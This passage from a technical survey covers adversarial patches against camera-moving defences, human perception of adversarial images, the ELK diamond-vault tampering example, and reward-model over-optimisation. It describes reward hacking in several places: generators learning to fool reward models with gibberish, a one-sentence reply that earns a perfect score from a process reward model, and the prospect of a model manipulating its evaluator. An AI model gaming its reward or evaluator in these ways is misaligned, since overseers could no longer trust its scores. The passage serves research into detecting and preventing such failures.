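| Trained perception model, random views | 31% |
| The same, with a trained policy for moving | 11% |
| The same, also trained with noise patches | 7% |

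Learning how to combine the views brought the biggest improvement, and choosing the views stopped about two thirds of the attacks that still succeeded. Random views were enough against the three attacks that did not account for changes of viewing angle in three dimensions. Those attacks succeeded 4 to 8% of the time against the ordinary network.

The system did less well in simulated street scenes, where attackers put patches on billboards to hide vehicles from a detector. The attacks cut the detector's average precision, a measure that combines missed objects with false alarms, from 46.6% to between 31% and 34%. Moving the camera raised it to about 39%, recovering roughly half of the loss.

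### Planning several moves ahead

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, found that the greedy camera often revisited positions. Their successor system, REIN-EAD, is designed to minimise the uncertainty left after the last of $H$ steps, not after each one. They proved that the best plan of this kind gains at least as much information as the greedy policy. This is close to true by definition, because the greedy route is one of the available plans. The proof does not show that a trained network will find the best plan.

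The training reward for each move is

$$r_t=L_{t-1}-\gamma L_t$$

where $L_t$ is the prediction error after step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, set at 0.95. When the rewards are added up with the same discount, all the intermediate errors cancel and leave $L_0-\gamma^H L_H$. The camera's moves cannot affect the first error, so only the last one counts, and a temporary rise in error on the way to a better view costs nothing. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding a fall in uncertainty without checking the answer against the true label. Face3DAdv then succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 7.4%, and they suggest that this reward encouraged confident mistakes.

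The new system learns by trial and error, so it does not need a differentiable simulator, and it can take more steps (16 on faces). It did about as well as its predecessor against the four standard attacks, again cutting their success rate by about 95%. Face3DAdv succeeded at impersonation 7.4% of the time, compared with 7.2% before, and at dodging 13.5% of the time, compared with 13.7%. These attacks were also more familiar to the new system than to its predecessor, because Yang and colleagues had trained it on patches from a gradient search.

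Another test of REIN-EAD used 1,192 scanned objects in 176 classes, with a patch covering a fifth of each object's bounding box as seen from the front. The camera could move up to 90 degrees to either side and from level with the object to directly above it. Three standard white-box attacks, which had full access to the classifier's inner workings, succeeded 94 to 100% of the time against an undefended classifier and 3 to 4% of the time against REIN-EAD. Three attacks without that access succeeded 59 to 96% of the time against the undefended classifier and 2 to 4% of the time against REIN-EAD. In a driving simulator, patches on the sides of cars reduced a detector's average precision from 81% to between 28% and 39%. With REIN-EAD, it stayed at 82% or more.

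### Attacks designed for the moving camera

The standard attacks did not account for how the camera chooses its moves, so both teams also tried adaptive attacks, which target the defence itself. One averages over random moves anywhere in the camera's range. Another is designed to push the system's belief as far as possible from what it would have been without the patch. A third is designed to make the policy keep the camera still, and a fourth uses gradients through the whole sequence of views and moves.

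The table gives the success rates. The last column shows the most resistant single-view defence, judging each defence by the strongest adaptive attack that Yang and colleagues report against it.

| Test | System | Standard attacks | Strongest adaptive attack | Best single-view defence, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Embodied Active Defense | 3–7% | 9% | 49% |
| Impersonation | REIN-EAD | 1–7% | 7% | 49% |
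| Dodging | Embodied Active Defense | 0–14% | 22% | 79% |
| Dodging | REIN-EAD | 1–14% | 14% | 79% |
| 3D objects | REIN-EAD | 3–4% | 29% | 45% |

On the scanned objects, the adaptive attack succeeded about seven times as often as the standard ones, so the defence cut attack success by 71% rather than the headline 95%. The single-view defences did much worse against the adaptive attack. PatchZero, which finds the patch and blanks it out, let through only 5 to 8% of the standard white-box attacks, but the adaptive attack beat it 81% of the time. The case for moving the camera is therefore stronger under adaptive attack than under the standard attacks.

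Even these figures may be too low. For dodging, the attack that followed the real path of the four-step camera succeeded 15.8% of the time, while a cruder attack that averaged over random moves succeeded 22.1% of the time. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the gradient search probably missed patterns that work. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gradients became too small or too large to be useful. Unreliable gradients had also hidden errors in the multi-resolution defence.

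Yang and colleagues could not run the attack along the full path on the 16-step system because it needed too much memory. The attack that averages over random moves succeeded at dodging 8.2% of the time, down from 22.1% for the four-step system. Longer planning may explain the drop, but nobody has tried the full-path attack, the most direct one, on the 16-step system.

The attackers also controlled only a small part of what the camera saw, whereas the turtle's designers controlled its entire surface. A small patch leaves most of the real face uncovered, and a change of angle can reveal more of it. When the patch grew from 8% to 12% of the image, Face3DAdv's success rate at dodging rose from about 14% to about 34% against both systems, even though the attack wasn't adapted to them.

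### People given a short look or a long one

People also choose their views, by moving their eyes or walking round an object. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, prevented this by showing each image for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, too short for a deliberate eye movement. Random black-and-white patterns followed each image to cut short further processing. The 38 participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

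Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so the researchers searched for image changes that fooled ten neural networks at once and hoped they would carry over to people. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the edges of the image as the eye does. The changes were visible, shifting pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. As a control, the researchers flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the image, which kept its strength but ruined its effect on networks.

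People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher in what appears to be the same experiment. Elsayed and colleagues also included images for which neither label was right, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. People had to choose "cat" or "dog", and they chose the label the search had targeted more often than chance. The changes therefore pushed people towards a particular answer and did not just make the images harder to see.

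Elsayed and colleagues thought that people with unlimited time were not fooled, based mainly on looking at the images and a small survey. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, people still got 13.5% of the adversarial images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The 4.6-point difference is at the lower end of the range for brief views. The two groups of participants were different, so it is hard to say how much the extra time helped. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the changes hid useful details, such as the shape of an ear.

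Three further experiments avoided this problem by asking a question that didn't involve the correct label. Each had nearly 400 participants, who saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. The changes were much smaller, ranging from 2 to 16 levels.

| The two versions | Question | Choices matching the networks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more catlike and less catlike to networks | Which is more like a cat? | 53–55% |
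| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same with the changes mirrored | Which is more like a cat? | 55–57% |
| One object altered towards two different classes | Which is more like one of those classes? | 55–57% |

In the last experiment, people answered questions that can sound absurd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. Their answers about the same pair of images depended on which class the question named, so they were not just picking the less distorted image. With the smallest changes to the images, people chose as the networks did 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. A network that had played no part in the search did so 85.3% of the time.

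A long look therefore does not remove the influence of the changes. When people had to name the object in a single image, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 levels, because the real object was much easier to see than the alteration. The bias appeared when the real object did not determine the answer. These experiments do not separate the benefit of moving the eyes from the benefit of more time to think. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which have little time to act during a brief view, may protect people.

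Researchers disagree about how far people and networks see the same thing in such images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess a machine's label for an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to superficial features such as colour, and reports that agreement dropped to near chance when the experimenters controlled the choice of images and labels. This objection applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest changes, which give people little to base a guess on.

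### The missing diamond

A new view helps only if it is likely to look different when the candidate is a forgery. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If $D$ means that the target is present, then after an observation $o$

$$\frac{P(D\mid o)}{P(\text{not }D\mid o)}=\frac{P(o\mid D)}{P(o\mid \text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}$$

When the forgery produces every observation with the same probability as the real thing, the first fraction on the right is 1. Every available view then has zero information gain, so the observer has no reason to prefer one over another.

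*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a well-known example. An automated vault guards a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's cameras and other sensors will record, and an algorithm searches for a plan whose predicted recordings look good. Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others allow a theft but tamper with the cameras so that they all still show the diamond. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds the possibility that someone replaces the diamond with a fake.

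Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the diamond is gone and the cameras are showing a false picture. The owner should still think the chance is one in ten after looking through one camera or a thousand. Choosing the cameras carefully makes no difference, because the interference affects them all. A glass fake is easier to expose, because a jeweller could test for a difference between glass and diamond, such as how quickly each conducts heat.

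Suppose there is also a scale under the diamond. It always shows the right weight when the diamond is there, and a thief who has fooled the cameras also fools the scale one time in five. If the scale shows the right weight, the chance that the diamond has gone falls from 10% to about 2%. If instead the method that fools the cameras automatically fools the scale, the chance stays at 10%. The post *some hacky elk ideas* makes the same point, that sensors kept out of the system's view help most when fooling them takes separate work. The scale's readings also have to stay out of the score that the search maximises, or the search will favour plans that fool the scale too.

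Christiano and colleagues also note that the recordings may be identical only after the interference. To predict the interference, the model must have picked up some earlier sign in the sensor data, but people do not know which sign to look for. The researchers therefore ask how to train the model to report what it has inferred about events that the cameras do not show.

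## Over-optimisation of learned reward models

Over-optimisation concerns the whole range of outputs a generator produces, whereas an adversarial input is a single candidate. It occurs when a search keeps raising the outputs' average score after their average quality has stopped improving. In the clearest cases, which Wahi describes, the average score rises from one step of the search to the next while the average quality falls. This can happen even if no output counts as an exploit. If a reward model slightly overrates length, for example, training may make all of a chatbot's answers a little longer and a little worse without making any single answer stand out.

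The search also usually has a different purpose, since engineers who train a chatbot against a reward model want better answers, whereas someone who attacks a classifier wants an error. But the training algorithm only makes high-scoring responses more probable. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article from an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, explains why such a search finds errors anyway. Suppose five possible actions are each worth 10, and our estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Five others are each worth −20, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. Although the errors are as often negative as positive, choosing the action with the highest estimate selects a bad one about 90% of the time. The best estimate among the good actions is usually about 12, and each bad action has a 37% chance of beating that. The underestimates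 don't cancel the overestimates, because the search never returns an option that we have badly underrated.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy. The usual wording is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

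Regressional Goodhart needs only random error. The proxy $\hat X$ equals the target $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the size of the effect. If $X$ and $Z$ are both normally distributed with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb E[X\mid \hat X]=\hat X\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

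If the noise varies as much as the target does, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. Noise of this kind can't make expected quality fall as the score rises, so a stronger search still gives better results.

In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches outputs for which the relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers of moderate length, among which the longer ones were always better. The model may reward length without limit, and a search will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. The point $10m$ in the example of two Gaussian classes is similar. Near the classes, a high score was good evidence of membership, but $10m$ is far from both.

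Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the target are correlated, but the search can raise the proxy without raising the target. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied are similar, since adding a "frog" pattern to a picture of a dog does not make it a picture of a frog.

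Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goals and knows about the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras. Such an agent causes the failure through one of the other three mechanisms.

Over-optimisation and adversarial inputs therefore coincide in the extremal and causal variants, where the same faults in the proxy produce the same bad outputs whoever runs the search. Regressional Goodhart makes scores too optimistic without producing exploits. The adversarial variant needs an opponent, such as the person streaming a pirated boxing match, and ordinary training has none unless the generator begins to manipulate its evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not extend to models that could.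 The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation of the evaluator among the recognised forms of reward hacking.

### The curves of 2022

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of outputs, and human judgements are too expensive for this. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model, a larger model that stands in for the true target, with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then ran a search against each proxy, using a 1.2-billion-parameter language model to generate outputs, and scored the results with the gold model.

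They measured how far the search had moved the generator by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score, $R$, fitted a different formula for each method of search:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $b$ determines how soon improvement turns into decline.

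For best-of-1000 on long texts, the divergence is close to the upper bound of 5.9 that Beirami and colleagues proved, so $d$ is about 2.4. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $a-2bd$, is zero. This happens at $d=a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. The gain falls to zero at $d=a/b$, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence at the peak. Best-of-n can therefore pass its peak, but further draws do harm slowly. If the peak for some proxy came at a thousand draws, losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 23.6, or about 50 billion draws.

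The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would therefore lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. The team acknowledges that the formula can't be right near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

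The best-of-n formula was chosen from results for up to 1,000 draws and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores, and $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than the smaller one because its gold score started higher, but the score peaked at almost the same divergence.

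KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved the generator much further than best-of-n did for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. Their method can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxies. The gold model was also a learned proxy for human approval and had the same architecture as the proxies, so real over-optimisation may be worse than the curves show.

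### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Researchers have found the same rise and fall with other kinds of proxy. Direct alignment methods train the generator to make the preferred response in each pair more probable, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the target and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training in which the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score reached 31.2%. The proxy score then kept rising to 72%, but the gold score declined and was lower at step 600 than at step 240.

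The decline can begin early. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only from numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps, and did so again after each update.

Over-optimisation can waste much of the search while doing little harm to quality. In an experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) that used a standard KL penalty, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in the proxy's score had no matching gain in the gold score, but the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing.

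Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an explanation for the early part of the curve and its upper limit. They treat the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. Best-of-n has a divergence of roughly $\log n$, so a search with divergence $K$ can gain about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This gain is proportional to $d$, as Gao and colleagues found for small distances.

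The data impose a second limit. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and it says nothing about the quality of any others. If only a fraction $p$ of responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, then the search chooses from about $2pM$ responses that it knows anything about. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain, $\Delta$, can't exceed either limit:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

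So more data raises the limit very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by 37% if every response suits every prompt, and by 84% if only one response in a hundred does. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Allowing less gives up possible gains, and allowing more risks over-optimisation with nothing to gain.

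They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score reached by best-of-n closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), so this test can't distinguish the two, but it rules out growth in proportion to $M$ (0.571) or $\sqrt{M}$ (0.803).

The theory explains why true quality rises and then plateaus, but not why it falls. In the proof, the proxy scores each response at its expected true quality given the data. The average score of the selected responses then equals their average true quality, so searching harder never makes them worse on average. Real reward models don't score responses this accurately. A fall in quality must come from scores that are systematically too high for the responses the search selects.

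Accuracy on ordinary comparisons is a poor guide to whether a reward model will be over-optimised. Gao and colleagues had suspected that two reward models with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons would withstand search equally well, and their results weakly supported this. But Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a case where more accurate judges gave worse results. Their judges were language models that compared two short stories, some giving only a verdict and others writing out their reasoning first. The gold model was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes, which it matched 79% of the time.

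At every size, judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model on stories by human writers more often than verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold model gave a higher rating to the generator trained against the verdict-only judge. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the generator's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. Without special training, the same judge was right only 60.0% of the time, compared with 83.2% after it, yet the generator trained against this less accurate version had reached 542 by the same step. With a trained verdict-only judge, the peak was 961.

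The team also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. A limited follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive. Still, the result fits the weak link that Liu and colleagues found between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and its performance on other tests.

### Gibberish with a high score

All these searches started from a language model that writes sensible text, and most stayed fairly close to it. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) asked how a reward model scores text that no ordinary search would reach. They mainly studied a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family of Liu and colleagues, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test.

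The attackers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the reward model's score, but a fixed scrambling step replaced each token the language model wrote with a different one before the reward model saw it. This turned sensible sentences into meaningless strings, so the language model could raise its score only by learning which outputs would become high-scoring gibberish. The attackers used only the scores and had no access to the inside of the reward model. They tested two kinds of scrambling on 100 new prompts, with eight responses to each.

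| Text that the reward model scored | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Gibberish found by search, first kind of scrambling | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish found by search, second kind of scrambling | 43.8 | 100% |

The best gibberish consisted of repeated fragments of code and of words from several languages, yet it scored on average 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead that large means that annotators would prefer the gibberish in all but about one in 260 billion comparisons.

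Unfamiliarity alone does not give text a high score. Random tokens are extremely unlike the training data, and they scored far below real answers. With the second kind of scrambling, the gibberish averaged −18.2 before the search, and only about 1% of it outscored GPT-5. The scrambling stayed the same throughout, so the 62-point rise came from the search. The reward model's training had left the scores of such text uncontrolled, and although most happened to be low, the search needed only a few high ones.

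These exceptions can be quite specific. With the first kind of scrambling, full responses of up to 2,048 tokens averaged more than 30, but their first 1,792 tokens alone scored only about 7. A second reward model, built on a different language model, also failed. It scored both kinds of searched gibberish (16.9 and 14.8 on average) above GPT-5's answers (8.1). Random tokens averaged −7.9.

The experiment combines over-optimisation with adversarial inputs. The search changed a whole distribution of outputs, as ordinary training does, and nearly every output was an exploit by itself. But the scrambling step and the absence of a KL penalty were deliberate choices that took the search far outside normal language. The results show that high-scoring gibberish exists and that a search using only scores can find it, but not that ordinary training would find it.

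### Models that score reasoning step by step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer, which should make it harder to satisfy with a bad argument. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models for mathematics. Two are Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that use the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. The third, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, is designed to find the first mistake, so the researchers used its lowest step score instead.

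Rewording a solution without changing its content hardly affected the scores. The models were less reliable at detecting real faults, such as a false assumption or a solution to a different problem, and different models missed different faults.

The researchers then used gradients to search for a string of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. For the smaller Skywork model, the string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. It also raised the average for eight flawed solutions not used in the search, from 0.31 to 0.92. For the larger Skywork model, the average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35.

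High-scoring strings for the smaller model did not depend on every token being exactly right. The researchers varied the tokens in the string they had found and measured the total reward over the region around it. For 100 tokens, this was 2.2 times the total around a random string. Someone trying to expose the exploit by making small changes to it might therefore find that it still scored well.

The same search failed against the Qwen model. The flawed solutions started with an average score of 0.66, and the best string of 100 tokens lowered this to 0.44. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that taking the lowest step score protects the model, because tokens that raise one step's score lower another's. But the search method may simply have been poor, since it was meant to raise the score and ended up lowering it.

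The researchers used reinforcement learning to show that the Qwen model could be fooled. They trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with the Qwen model's scores as the only reward. Within 100 training steps, its outputs scored a perfect 1.0, but none of its answers was correct. It had learned to reply to every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so the lowest score of any solution step is high. The gradient search could not have found this exploit because it could only add tokens to a flawed solution, which left the flaw in place.

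With the smaller Skywork model as the reward, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The paper's summary reports rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4% overall. One year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 4% is about one correct answer. The small model being trained could solve almost none of the problems before training, so the experiment shows a lack of improvement more than a loss of ability.

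To find out what had raised the Skywork score, the team reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.25 before training and 0.64 after, and rewording lowered it to 0.47. Style therefore accounts for about 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rewording, but so few answers were right that better mathematics can't explain most of it.

### The KL penalty, and errors near and far

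The standard protection against over-optimisation is to charge the generator for moving away from where it started. Wang and colleagues write the usual objective as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the generator in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A response that originally had one chance in a million, and scores 10 points more than all the others, ends up with a probability of about 2% if $\beta$ is 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, its probability is 99.8%.

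The penalty works well against exploits that the original generator would hardly ever produce. Suppose a generator writes only the gibberish that scored 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, and each of the 2,048 tokens has become ten times as probable on average. The divergence is then $2{,}048\times\log 10$, or about 4,700. With $\beta=0.02$, the penalty is 94 points, much more than the gibberish gains, but with $\beta=0.005$ it is only 24 points, too little to cancel the gain.

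The generator can exploit errors on common outputs, unlike errors on rare ones, without moving far from where it started. Wahi shows this with two proxies and a generator that has five possible outputs. Proxy A overrates two outputs that are rare at the start, while Proxy B badly overrates the most common one.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
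| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true quality is 0.31 at the start. With so few outputs, the effect of best-of-n sampling can be calculated exactly.

| Draws | Quality with proxy A | Divergence with A | Quality with proxy B | Divergence with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
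| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 1.11 | below 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 3.35 | below 0.01 | 0.69 |

With proxy A, quality more than doubles, peaks at eight draws, and then declines towards 0.10 as the search settles on output e. Limiting divergence to about 1.1 would keep nearly all of the benefit and prevent the decline. With proxy B, two draws already remove two fifths of the original quality, and the only limit that helps is one that forbids search entirely.

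Varying the KL penalty gives the same pattern. With proxy A, quality peaks at about 0.67 when $\beta$ is about 0.17, and falls to 0.40 when $\beta$ is reduced to 0.05. With proxy B, the same $\beta$ of 0.17 lowers quality from 0.31 to 0.19.

Wahi also shows that if the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width $W$, a search with divergence $K$ can increase the average gap between score and quality by at most $W\sqrt{K/2}$. Because of the square root, even a small divergence allows a fairly large increase. For proxy B, $W$ is 0.95, so two draws could increase the gap by up to 0.27, and they increase it by 0.23. The limit applies only to the increase, and proxy B already overrated the average output by 0.44 before the search.

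However, checking a sample of ordinary outputs would lead us to reject proxy B and accept proxy A, because their initial correlations with true quality are −0.43 and 0.93 respectively. A small amount of search improves the target if the proxy and target are positively correlated over the generator's current outputs, and makes it worse if they are negatively correlated. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* uses similar reasoning to judge a proxy without training against it. Testing and the penalty therefore complement each other, since testing finds large errors near the starting point and the penalty keeps the search away from errors further out. An error that affects one output in fifty could escape both, because it is too rare to change the correlation much and too common for the penalty to keep the search away from it.

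Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, report something like proxy B in a real language model, although they wrote the scoring formula by hand. The formula rewarded answers to yes-or-no legal questions for citations, legal jargon and length. Training included a KL penalty with $\beta=0.02$. The average answer grew from 107 words to 193, until most answers reached the maximum length and stopped before the final line, where the verdict belonged. The share with a readable verdict fell from 90% to 11%, and accuracy fell from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 7%. There was no early period of improvement. Answers vary in length anyway, so the generator could exploit the formula without doing anything unusual.

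Even against distant errors, the penalty may do no more than stop the search early. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved. At a given divergence, adding a penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The penalty can also fail if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses heavy-tailed errors, which become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that one output in a trillion has an error above a million. A generator that produces such outputs one time in a thousand raises its average score by at least 1,000, but its divergence is only about 0.02. The other 999 outputs are the same as before, so there is almost no real improvement.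 If the errors were normally distributed, the one-in-a-trillion error would be about seven standard deviations. The same change would then raise the average score by 0.007 standard deviations, and even a modest penalty would outweigh it.

According to the same paper, training need not end this way, because other solutions also score highly and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. An upper limit on the reward rules this outcome out but does not help against errors on common outputs. Wahi's proxy B, for example, never gives a score above 0.90.

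## Fresh labels and more judges

A judge here is anything that scores candidates, such as a reward model or a set of hidden test labels. Each score gives the searcher a little information about the judge. If the judge never changes, the searcher can combine information from many scores, and a high score becomes weaker and weaker evidence of the target. A KL penalty limits how far the search goes but doesn't correct the judge's errors. Correcting them requires new labels, or other judges that make different errors.

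### What a fixed judge gives away

The organiser of a machine-learning competition usually publishes the test examples but hides their labels. Contestants submit lists of answers, and a leaderboard shows what share of each list is right. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant can climb the leaderboard without looking at the examples.

Suppose there are 10,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and the contestant submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list has 5,000 right answers, give or take 50. Reversing every answer in a list with 4,960 right gives a list with 5,040 right, so the contestant reverses all the lists that scored below half. The lists are now 50.4% right on average. The contestant then takes a majority vote of the lists on each label. About 504 of the 1,000 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of 16, so the majority is right on about 60% of the labels.

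On fresh labels the same method of voting would be right only 50% of the time, because the contestant has learned nothing about the examples. Most of the false gain comes from combining the scores, since the luckiest single list would reach only about 51.7%. With $k$ lists and $n$ labels, the final score is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 lists it would be 79%.

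Blum and Hardt's own version of the attack discards the low-scoring lists and would score about 57% in this example. They ran it on 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final list scored well above half on those 4,000 and about half on the rest. Kaggle, which hosts many such competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, but this rounding would not stop the attack on any set of up to ten billion labels.

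Adding random noise to every displayed score makes the attack harder. A list's true score differs from 50% by only about half a percentage point, so if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the contestant often reverses the wrong lists. The majority vote then reaches only 52.4%, and getting to 60% would take about 17,000 lists instead of 1,000. Extra labels also help more with noise, since having ten times as many makes about a hundred times as many queries safe, rather than ten times as many.

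Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind against any strategy in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). As Blum and Hardt report the result, the error of an efficient method grows roughly as $k^{1/5}/n^{2/5}$ for $k$ queries and $n$ labels, so the number of safe queries again grows with the square of the number of labels. Other researchers have shown that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can handle many more queries than this if it has to answer every one accurately.

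Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, gets past this limit by withholding most new scores. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a margin of one percentage point in the example above, about one random list in 44 would pass 51% when the displayed score is 50%. After that, only about one in 30,000 would pass 52%. The 1,000 lists would therefore change the display about once, and the contestant would learn almost nothing from the others.

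The proof counts the histories of displayed scores that a contestant could see. With a margin of $\eta$, the displayed score can improve at most about $1/\eta$ times, so there are relatively few such histories and few lists that any strategy could submit. The hidden labels only have to be representative for those lists. The error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

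The Ladder's drawback is that contestants can't see whether a small change helped, but the rankings barely changed when Blum and Hardt used it to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition. A contestant with several accounts gets more information, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels the Ladder needs then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

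These methods protect a judge whose labels are correct but limited in number. A reward model also has errors built into its weights, and hiding its scores doesn't correct them. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by a margin larger than the gap between those answers and random tokens. Noise large enough to hide that margin would also hide the gap.

### Labelling what the search found

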